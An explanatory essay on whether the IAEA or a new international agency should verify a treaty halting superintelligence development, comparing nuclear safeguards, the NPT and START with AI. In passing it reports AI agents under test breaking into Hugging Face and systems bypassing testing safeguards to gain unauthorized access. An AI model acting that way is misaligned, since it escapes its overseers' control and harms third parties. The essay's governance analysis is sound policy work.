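# Should the IAEA verify a halt on superintelligence, or should a new agency?

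## The IAEA, a halt on superintelligence, and three meanings of "an IAEA for AI"

A halt on superintelligence is an international prohibition on developing artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. No such prohibition is in force, though several groups have drafted treaties that would impose one. Any such treaty needs a verifier, because a state that gives up a technology its rivals also want will ask for evidence that they have given it up too. The verifier could be the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which already inspects a dangerous technology, or a dedicated agency that states would found under its own treaty.

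People rarely put the choice that way in public debate. Politicians and company heads tend to call for "an IAEA for AI", which can mean either option or neither.

### What a halt would forbid, and the work of its agency

Treaty drafters target the activities that would lead to superintelligence, above all large-scale training, because nobody has yet built a superintelligent system that a treaty could describe and ban as it can a type of warhead. In training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers step by step, which occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure the computation involved, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A halt would usually cap the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. It might also prohibit some research, since a more efficient training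 method produces the same ability with less compute and could therefore stay under the cap. Draft treaties differ on where to set the cap.

The halt agency, meaning whatever body verifies compliance, would probably start with a register of how many chips exist, who owns them and where they are. This is a sensible place to start because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large training run needs a great many of them in one place or on one network. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare what they find with the register. They would also have to establish what the chips are doing, which is harder because a rack of processors training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions with a permitted model.

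After that, the work is no longer technical. Suppose a thousand chips are missing from a declared site. The operator blames a clerical error, and the inspectors cannot rule that out. Somebody with authority has to decide whether the state has broken its obligations. If it has, the agency has to report the violation to the other parties or to the United Nations Security Council. The agency would normally leave any punishment to states, which might fail to act.

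### What the IAEA is

The IAEA originated in "Atoms for Peace", a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He offered to share civilian nuclear technology while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that he also wanted to legitimize a risky technology, turn public attention from the military atom to the peaceful one, and shape the emerging world order. Governments approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in 1956, and it entered into force in 1957. The IAEA is autonomous but belongs to the UN system. It still pursues both aims of Eisenhower's offer, promoting peaceful nuclear technology and checking that states do not use it for weapons.

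Three organs run the IAEA. All member states, about 180, meet once a year in the General Conference, which approves the budget and any amendment to the Statute. The Board of Governors, with 35 members, meets several times a year and makes most of the important decisions, including whether a state has kept its obligations. The secretariat, under a Director General, employs the inspectors and analysts. In a disputed case, the secretariat supplies the evidence and the Board votes on what to conclude from it, as it did in 2006 when it reported Iran to the Security Council.

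The IAEA calls its inspection system safeguards. A state declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras in place for the months between visits. Analysts then compare the declarations with the measurements and look for material missing from declared stocks and nuclear activity that the state never declared.

A country's duty to admit inspectors to its reactors comes from a safeguards agreement, a treaty it signs with the IAEA separately from becoming a member. In the early years these agreements covered only particular facilities or supplies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 widened the coverage by requiring every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes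 (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), but they have opened some civilian facilities to the agency by voluntary agreement. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

When states wrote the NPT, the IAEA was already more than ten years old, and they gave it the new and much larger task of verifying the treaty rather than creating another agency. A halt treaty could in principle do the same, by containing the prohibition and naming the IAEA as verifier, if the IAEA's Statute allows it. But the NPT exempts the United States and China from the full inspection it requires of nearly every other country, and a halt would have to bind those two first because they lead the development of AI. Comprehensive, compulsory inspection in both countries would therefore be as new to the IAEA as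 to a new agency.

### Three meanings of the slogan

"An IAEA for AI" most often means a new body that resembles the IAEA. It would have a founding treaty, a board, inspectors and perhaps some link to the Security Council. Its members, budget and experts would be separate from the IAEA's, and the IAEA itself would not change.

The phrase can also mean that the IAEA itself takes on AI. Its existing Board would judge compliance, its General Conference would approve the funding, and its secretariat would hire data-centre experts to work alongside its centrifuge experts. The IAEA's Statute would have to contain a legal basis for this work or be amended to add one.

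In its loosest sense, "an IAEA for AI" means any international AI regulator, including one that would inspect nothing. The phrase can appear in a headline about a forum that agrees on technical standards or a panel that tests models companies volunteer, but neither body could verify a halt.

People apply arguments about one meaning to another, where they are weaker or irrelevant. The IAEA's decades of field experience are a reason to use the IAEA, but a much weaker reason to found a new agency modeled on it, since that agency would start with no experienced inspectors. Similarly, complaints about the politics of the IAEA's present Board count against giving the IAEA the job, but not against creating a new agency with a differently composed board.

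### Who meant what in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did the most to popularize the comparison. In testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, as Röhrlich recounts, he cited the successful creation of the IAEA as a historical precedent for regulating technology. Later that month, he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a post on the governance of superintelligence that they thought the world would eventually need "something like" an IAEA for the most advanced projects. This is the first of the three meanings, a new body modeled on the IAEA. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how developers deployed the resulting systems.

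Without asking for a halt, they proposed an authority to supervise companies, including OpenAI, that would keep building AI. This resembles Röhrlich's account of Eisenhower, who proposed an inspectorate partly to make nuclear technology respectable. She also observes that whoever writes the rules for a technology is claiming leadership in it. An agency verifying a halt would need a different bargain from the IAEA's, because it would have no peaceful superintelligence to share in return for inspection.

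In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and added that only member states could create one. This, too, would be a new body. A month later he told the Security Council that other possible models included the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does no inspections. By then his position had begun to move towards the loosest of the three meanings, and by late 2026 it had moved further.

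### The Call of 21 September 2026

The slogan returned three years later with government support. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 21 September, as the General Assembly's high-level week opened in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time. The appeal mentions recent systems that bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems.

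Støre gathered support partly by text message. He said Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada had replied within ten minutes that he was in, according to *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

The signatories make three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation. The third demand, the one that matters for a halt agency, is that UN member states build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards ...". The institution would convene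 states when a capability threshold was crossed.

The statement is carefully worded and calls for less than some headlines suggested. States would *explore* an institution to *enable* verification, which could mean employing its own inspectors or publishing methods for others to use. When a model crosses a threshold, the prescribed response is a meeting. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify the thresholds.

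The Call also does not propose a slowdown or a pause, according to *AI*, an article on the Greek news site Enikos that relayed an interview Stubb and Støre gave to Politico. Enikos reported that the group wanted to concentrate on managing risks. The Call is therefore evidence that governments want oversight of frontier AI, but not that they support a halt. An institution that met all of its terms might still have no power to verify one.

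In the same week, Anthony Aguirre, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' calls in *Statement* (2026) but wanted more. Among other measures, he called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But even he asked each country to enforce the halt separately, through its own licensing and market rules, and he proposed no international verifier.

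#### Signatories and absentees

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed at the launch, according to the Finnish-language release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Several newspapers reported 22 countries. The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other signatories include the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain, the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. More leaders can still sign.

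The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times, or Italy and Poland, according to the Romanian site DCNews. Reporter.gr writes that most of the governments that pushed hardest for global safeguards buy advanced AI but do not host the companies that make it, and that many analysts doubted a standard-setting body could achieve much without Washington and Beijing. Their absence would be a bigger problem for a halt. A standards body with twenty willing members can still publish standards, but inspectors would have almost nothing to verify if a halt left out the two leading developers.

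#### What Stubb and Støre had in mind

The Call does not mention the IAEA; the comparison comes from the interviews. According to Enikos, Stubb told Politico that his side's personal preference was a new organization similar to the IAEA within the UN framework, but that he wanted to keep the question open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the body would be under the UN. DCNews gives the same account and interprets the caveat as a reference to President Donald Trump's dislike of the UN.

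Støre also made the comparison in remarks to the Norwegian outlet VG, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. He told Politico he hoped the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the matter, because the UN is large and those groups are more focused.

Stubb therefore belongs with Altman, under the first meaning, though he left open whether the body should be inside or outside the UN. Støre seems to belong there too, but he made a comparison, which is less definite than a proposal. Carney is harder to place, but he fits the loosest meaning best. According to Reporter.gr, he has suggested a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits, and nothing in that description requires inspectors.

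Guterres welcomed the Call, as Hindustan Times reported, and repeated nearly word for word its third demand, to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution for standards, verification and convening states. He did not renew his 2023 support for an agency modelled on the IAEA.

### From New York to Bridgetown

Trump responded within days, telling the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) compares these remarks with China's. Beijing had not joined the Call either, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a consensus-based global governance framework soon. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, they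 agreed on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents. Trump explained afterwards why he did not want deeper cooperation: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

Any agency verifying a halt, whether the IAEA or a new one, would need the consent that Trump was refusing. He objected to global control itself, so giving the job to the IAEA would not address his objection.

Singapore, a signatory, made a more concrete proposal. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the UN's approach to climate change. In the same speech, which The Irish Times quoted, he said the world might also need an institution to handle technical standards for AI, as existing bodies do in other fields. That would be a regulator only in the loosest sense, although states can add stricter protocols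 to a framework convention later.

Governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Stubb joined by video. Ten days later, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the two presidents had come no closer to agreement at talks in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control.

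The UN and Barbados then held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Stubb–Støre Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

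Guterres, who was to leave office at the end of December, used the occasion to urge member states to develop within a year a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He said he did not want to stop innovation (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Berliner Zeitung reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* that he sought compatible national approaches, not a single rulebook. The newspaper described the closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

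The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he mentioned nuclear energy once, alongside aviation and medicine, as an industry that had earned trust because governments held its makers to account. In three years he had gone from citing nuclear energy as a model for an agency to citing it as an example of corporate accountability.

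### The IAEA itself

Altman, Guterres, Stubb and Støre all invoked the IAEA, but none of them proposed giving it the work. The September Call comes closest by referring to "existing international mechanisms", but it names none of them, and the same sentence refers to *creating* an institution, which suggests a new body rather than the IAEA. These statements therefore don't support using the IAEA itself, and that option has to be judged on its merits.

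Using the IAEA has at least one obvious merit, since the agency already exists. Matthias Spielkamp, who directs the Berlin civil-rights organization AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call because a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, while the companies carry on regardless. He would rather the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws, with prison terms and fines in the billions for offenders, as cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The nuclear precedent supports him on timing. Röhrlich notes that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority, and that states ended up with the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

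Using the IAEA, which already has a board, a headquarters and trained inspectors, would shorten that wait by less than it might seem. States would still have to negotiate the halt itself, and the IAEA would still have to recruit people who can tell a training run from ordinary computing. If its Statute needed an amendment, the member states would have to ratify that as well.

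## Whether the comparison between nuclear technology and AI holds

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" seldom spell out the argument behind the phrase. It goes roughly like this: states created an agency to inspect a dangerous technology, AI is dangerous in a similar way, and so a similar agency could inspect AI. The word "similar" hides a good deal. An agency like the IAEA seems to depend on certain conditions, and the comparison is only as good as AI's match with each of them:

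1. States agree that the danger is grave.
2. Governments control the technology.
3. Inspectors can separate dangerous uses from harmless ones.
4. States get a benefit in return for accepting inspection.
5. The states that matter most accept inspection.

Critics of the comparison usually test whether AI meets the conditions thought necessary for verification, and assume that nuclear technology does. If nuclear technology never met one of these conditions, the IAEA has managed without it, and AI's failure to meet it matters less.

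Most scholars who make the comparison have reservations about it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limitations. She doesn't count how many works take each position, but the number she cites for each common objection roughly indicates how widespread it is: four on the difficulty of monitoring software, three on the lack of agreement about AI's risks, two on the prominent role of private companies and other non-state actors, and one each on the speed of AI development and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement.

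Opinion also split by profession, at least early on. In a 2023 essay for the think tank CIRSD, Backovsky and Bryson defended the comparison and listed AI experts such as Gary Marcus among the supporters of an IAEA-like body and nuclear experts such as Ian Stewart among the opponents.

### Agreement about the danger

Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that urgent threats drove states to develop safeguards, so states must agree that a threat is credible, and on what it consists of, before they will act on it together. He thought nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, though he wanted the search for such paths to continue.

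In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) also compare the evidence for the two dangers. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, and Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could make the planet uninhabitable for humans. For AI, they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk on that scale. They worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

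Belfield (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, where he answers three standard criticisms of the comparison, including this lack of agreement. He sees a "remarkable degree of agreement" among the key states that frontier AI could pose serious challenges to national security. He grants that scientists have reached no consensus on future systems, and expects government testing of new models to supply the missing evidence. His view has some diplomatic support. Wasil notes in *Do We Want an IAEA for AI?* that the states at the first global AI Safety Summit in November 2023 recognized that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic harm".

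That is enough agreement for joint testing or incident reports, which is roughly what Belfield wants at the start. For a halt, governments would have to believe that superintelligence is so dangerous that nobody should build it, themselves included. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt its development for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies extreme AI risk. They acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China, the two most important governments, was concerned enough to agree to stop. The hotline that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 suggests that both take accidents seriously, but it commits neither of them to restraint.

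Testing may not provide the missing evidence either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses the IAEA as a template for AI, points out that evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A test that finds such a capability could therefore persuade a doubtful government, but one that finds none would be weak evidence of safety. Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, and if states wait for evidence as plain as Hiroshima, a halt will come too late. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue from probability, saying that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt.

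The nuclear history is more complicated than critics of the comparison suggest. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons; several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not prevent it. Shared fear also did little to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union, which both knew what their weapons could do and still went on to build thousands of them. So states did not need complete agreement to found the IAEA, but they founded it to restrain other countries' weapons programmes, which is much easier for a great power to accept than stopping its own.

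### Companies and governments

When the IAEA began, states largely controlled the riskiest nuclear technology, whereas companies lead the development of AI. In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*. They argue that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how, and that companies have every incentive to look for loopholes. They cite Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which they say repeatedly found ways around US export controls.

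Oversight looks manageable in Belfield's account of the industry, because he expects the largest training runs to be too expensive for nearly everyone. Regulators could then concentrate on five to ten companies. By 2030, if past trends continue, one such run could use tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. A government could let a company accumulate that many chips only if it submits to oversight.

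I think the objection runs together ownership and jurisdiction. -- 

A treaty binds states, which then regulate the companies on their territory. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model because it makes each country answerable for what its companies do in space. A government can close a data centre it does not own, but it will know less than the company about what is happening inside, and it may hesitate to hurt firms its economy depends on.

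In his reply, Belfield also explicitly assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute. His case would be much weaker if better algorithms made huge sites unnecessary, or if developers learned to spread one training run across many small sites.

### Where the line between safe and dangerous runs

Klyman and Piliero think that nuclear technology has a natural dividing line, because a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. An agreement can therefore permit the reactors and forbid the other two activities, as US nuclear-energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries aim to do. AI has no separate harmful mode, because the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

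Röhrlich disputes the nuclear half of that contrast. Most proliferation crises, she writes, involved opposing views of where the line between peaceful and military use lay, and states settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. Klyman and Piliero's own example supports her. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, yet a French reprocessing plant was under IAEA safeguards in 2022, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace, a Japanese disarmament project.

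Negotiators could draw a line for AI too, and those who want a halt would base it on the amount of computation used in training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Because these limits depend only on computation, inspectors would not have to guess whether a model will design medicines or poisons.

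A limit on size has two drawbacks. It forbids useful models along with dangerous ones, because more powerful AI is also more dangerous, as Scher (2025) told a seminar in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. The limit also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 81 times as much compute, about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, at the start. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research as well, but Scher calls verifying those restrictions one of the plan's weak points.

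A more basic objection is that AI does not depend on a material that suppliers can control. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel". That regime works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and Chinese manufacturers may in time learn to make their own. Knowledge and trained models can spread without limit. Afina and Lewis likewise call AI "essentially software-based" and doubt that anyone could contain it.

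Belfield agrees that this description fits a finished model, but not the process of making one, which needs expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. He adds that the sensitive goods nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The chip supply is easier to control today than the nuclear supply was, but that may change.

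In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, applied the objection to a ban. He told Lenta.ru, for *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that calls for a comprehensive prohibition are politically understandable, but that verification would be "practically impossible" in technical terms. States may keep their most advanced work secret, he said, and AI has many users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, and can be built into many systems. He also thought that the Pentagon's position would carry weight.

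Most of those reasons explain why nobody could recall the AI that people already use. A halt would leave that AI in place and prevent the training of stronger AI, so the number of users matters little. Klyman and Piliero come close to conceding this when they say that governments might control who can build the most advanced models, although stopping the spread of a released model is nearly impossible. Kozyulin's point about secrecy is harder to answer. A hidden training programme would defeat a halt, and chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation that could reveal them.

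### What states get in return

The NPT is a trade in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear-weapon states agree to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that comply with safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which summarizes the treaty this way following an earlier analysis by Klein and Patrick, proposes a similar trade for AI, in which a country that seriously or repeatedly broke the rules could lose access to shared computing power.

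Belfield would also use compute as an incentive, by letting only countries whose AI regulation met the new agency's standards import the most advanced chips. But his agency would promote AI as well as inspect it, and he says it "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development". A halt agency could offer the same incentive, but its purpose would be to prevent that development.

Scher and colleagues keep as much of the bargain as they can. Countries that joined their halt could keep using chips in monitored facilities and running existing AI, while countries that stayed out would get no chips. This offer matters to countries like Kenya and Norway, which depend on imported chips. Horowitz and Kahn expect that states would have less reason to stockpile controlled chips if freely available models became good enough for most business and military purposes, which would make the offer somewhat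 less attractive.

The United States has little to gain from such an offer, because its own companies design the chips. China might welcome the chips that Washington now withholds, though perhaps not for long if its manufacturers catch up. Both countries would also be giving up a lot. Scher compares AI with the refrigerants that states banned under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. The market for those refrigerants was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. The first figure measures sales and the second measures share value, and Scher's rough estimate of the true difference is about thirtyfold.

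A halt could offer the two leading states each other's restraint. That may be worth a great deal to them, but most countries accepted nuclear inspectors for a different benefit.

### Unequal duties under the NPT

Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute titled a 2023 article *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*. Belfield answers this remaining criticism by citing assessments that the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. Even Afina and Lewis, who reject the model for AI, call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

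But it matters which states were involved in that success. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, the agency had comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states as of May 2023. The NPT requires these agreements of states without nuclear weapons.

The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements, which the IAEA describes in *Legally bound*. Each state lists the facilities it is willing to open, leaving out sites with military activities, and the IAEA may choose some of the listed facilities for safeguards. The state can later withdraw material from safeguards on terms set out in the agreement. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that material in the selected facilities had remained in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

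The selection is small. For 2022, Hiroshima for Global Peace lists one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China, and one storage facility in the United States, which then had more than ninety working power reactors. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in these countries.

The five nuclear-weapon states' reasons for offering inspection explain its scale. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, explains in *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that other countries feared a commercial disadvantage if safeguards burdened only their nuclear industries. The offers also softened the complaint that the NPT discriminates between states. They were never meant to show that the five had no nuclear weapons, since everyone knows they do.

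If a halt treaty copied this arrangement, the United States and China would each send the agency a list of data centres, leaving out any that the military used. The agency would choose one or two in each country and confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model there. Each government would learn almost nothing about the other's remaining data centres. Inspection matters most in these two countries. Klyman and Piliero estimate that they control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

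In the comparison's defence, both countries admit IAEA inspectors and have signed versions of the Additional Protocol, so neither rejects international inspection in principle. Inspection can also expand over time, as the IAEA's did, and Belfield would have an AI agency develop in the same gradual way, starting with cooperation among US allies. But the expansion of nuclear safeguards largely left out the nuclear-weapon states, whose inspections were still voluntary and few more than fifty years after the NPT entered into force. Under a halt, inspections of the two main parties could not wait that long.

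Hatz's list of common critiques of an "IAEA for AI" omits this problem. Elsewhere in her review, she treats it as a matter of fairness and reports the worry that a club of advanced states would deepen inequality between countries. Fairness may be the main issue for a regulator that shares the benefits of AI, but the larger problem for a halt is that the exempt states would be the ones most able to build superintelligence.

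### Arms reduction as a closer model

Washington and Moscow have limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, they accepted equal ceilings on long-range nuclear weapons, exchanged data and sent their own inspectors to each other's bases. Scher cites START as a precedent for a halt, and notes that such bilateral treaties created no third-party body to carry them out.

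| | NPT: states without nuclear weapons | NPT: nuclear-weapon states | START | A halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Acquire no nuclear weapons | Keep weapons, but do not spread them | Stay under equal ceilings | Build no superintelligence |
| Open to inspection | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Civilian sites that the state offers | Declared weapons and bases | Data centres and chip stocks, public and private |
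| Inspectors | IAEA | IAEA | The other party | Still to be decided |

START fits the relationship between the United States and China better than the NPT does, because both parties were powerful, distrusted each other and had the same duties. It fits badly in other respects. Its inspectors counted government-owned weapons at sites that governments had declared. A few hidden warheads would not have changed the balance between arsenals of thousands, but one hidden superintelligence could be decisive. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

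A treaty between the United States and China would also not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A workable halt would therefore need a treaty like START between the two leaders and one like the NPT for other states. START alone took nine years of intermittent talks. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the task, as they do for nuclear weapons.

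Rivals also have to find the terms fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organization control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. A halt agreed while one country was well ahead could raise the same suspicion, because it would preserve that country's lead in existing AI.

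The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, but an AI agreement might instead require it of the leading state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over American progress. To avoid war, the two countries make a mostly one-way agreement under which China monitors American AI development.

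### The danger to the builder

Advocates of a halt reply that the incentives are different. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, but Scher argues that superintelligence is "self-destructive", because if its goals conflict with ours it will kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that understood this would have no reason to cheat on a halt. The United States and China could then accept terms that no nuclear-weapon state has accepted for its arsenal, since neither would be giving up anything it could safely use.

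How far this works depends on what a government believes. Suppose it puts the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at *p*. Let *V* be the value of the advantage it would gain by keeping control, and *L* the loss if it failed. If its rival is keeping the treaty, cheating looks worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

With invented numbers, if the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, a government cheats only if it puts the risk below 1%. One that believes in a 10% risk stays out, and one that believes in a risk of one in a thousand goes ahead. (Real governments do not calculate like this, but the direction of the effect should be the same.)

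The problem is therefore a government that doubts the danger, and some of what the halt's own supporters write could encourage it. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence under its builder's control might bring "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". Horowitz and Kahn, from the opposite camp, think the concept is ambiguous and unproven but concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage. A leader who believes in these benefits but dismisses the danger has a stronger motive to cheat than a country that wants nuclear weapons. In September, Trump refused to "integrate" with China because America was ahead, which suggests that he sees mainly the benefits. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so several later governments would have to share the signing government's belief in the danger.

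Even a frightened government may cheat if it expects its rival to do so. Holding back would then add little safety, because the catastrophe could come anyway, while building superintelligence first would at least offer a chance of control. Something like this already happens among companies. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization, but, as Scher and colleagues recount, he has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Scher worries that the United States and China would each divert some chips to a secret project before inspectors arrived.

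The argument from self-destruction could make the two leading countries more willing to allow inspection, but they would still need to be inspected. The argument also gives a halt one advantage over the NPT, because a halt would forbid superintelligence to everyone, while the NPT lets five states keep the nuclear weapons it forbids to others.

### From a similar agency to the IAEA itself

If AI did meet all five conditions, inspections like the IAEA's could work for it, and states would have good reason to set up an agency with comparable powers, but this wouldn't establish that the IAEA should be that agency.

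The positions in this debate show that whether the nuclear comparison holds is a separate question from whether to create a new agency. Belfield defends the comparison and wants a new International AI Agency. Scher, who borrows from the NPT and START, also wants a new body, whose initials, also IAIA, imitate the IAEA's. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model altogether but are open to expanding an existing organization, and suggest the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications.

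A case for the IAEA has to be based on what its Statute allows, what its inspectors can do, and whether the United States and China would trust its Board, not on a resemblance between chips and uranium.

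## Whether the IAEA's Statute can cover AI

Unlike a government, which can pass a law to regulate AI, the IAEA has to find its authority in its Statute. The IAEA's legal office describes the Statute as the basis, "express or implied", for everything the agency does, so the agency may have some powers that the Statute doesn't spell out.

Whether the Statute leaves enough room for AI matters because a halt agency would have to make accusations, and a state accused of hiding a training run could reply that the agency had no right to look. Members already use the Statute this way in nuclear disputes. In July 2026 the Permanent Mission of Iran to the UN in Vienna (2026) marked the Statute's anniversary by complaining about the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards", when its founding mission was to spread the benefits of atomic energy. A state accused over its data centres would have a much stronger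 argument than Iran has over its reactors.

### What the text covers

The agency's objectives under Article II are to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), contains no reference to computers.

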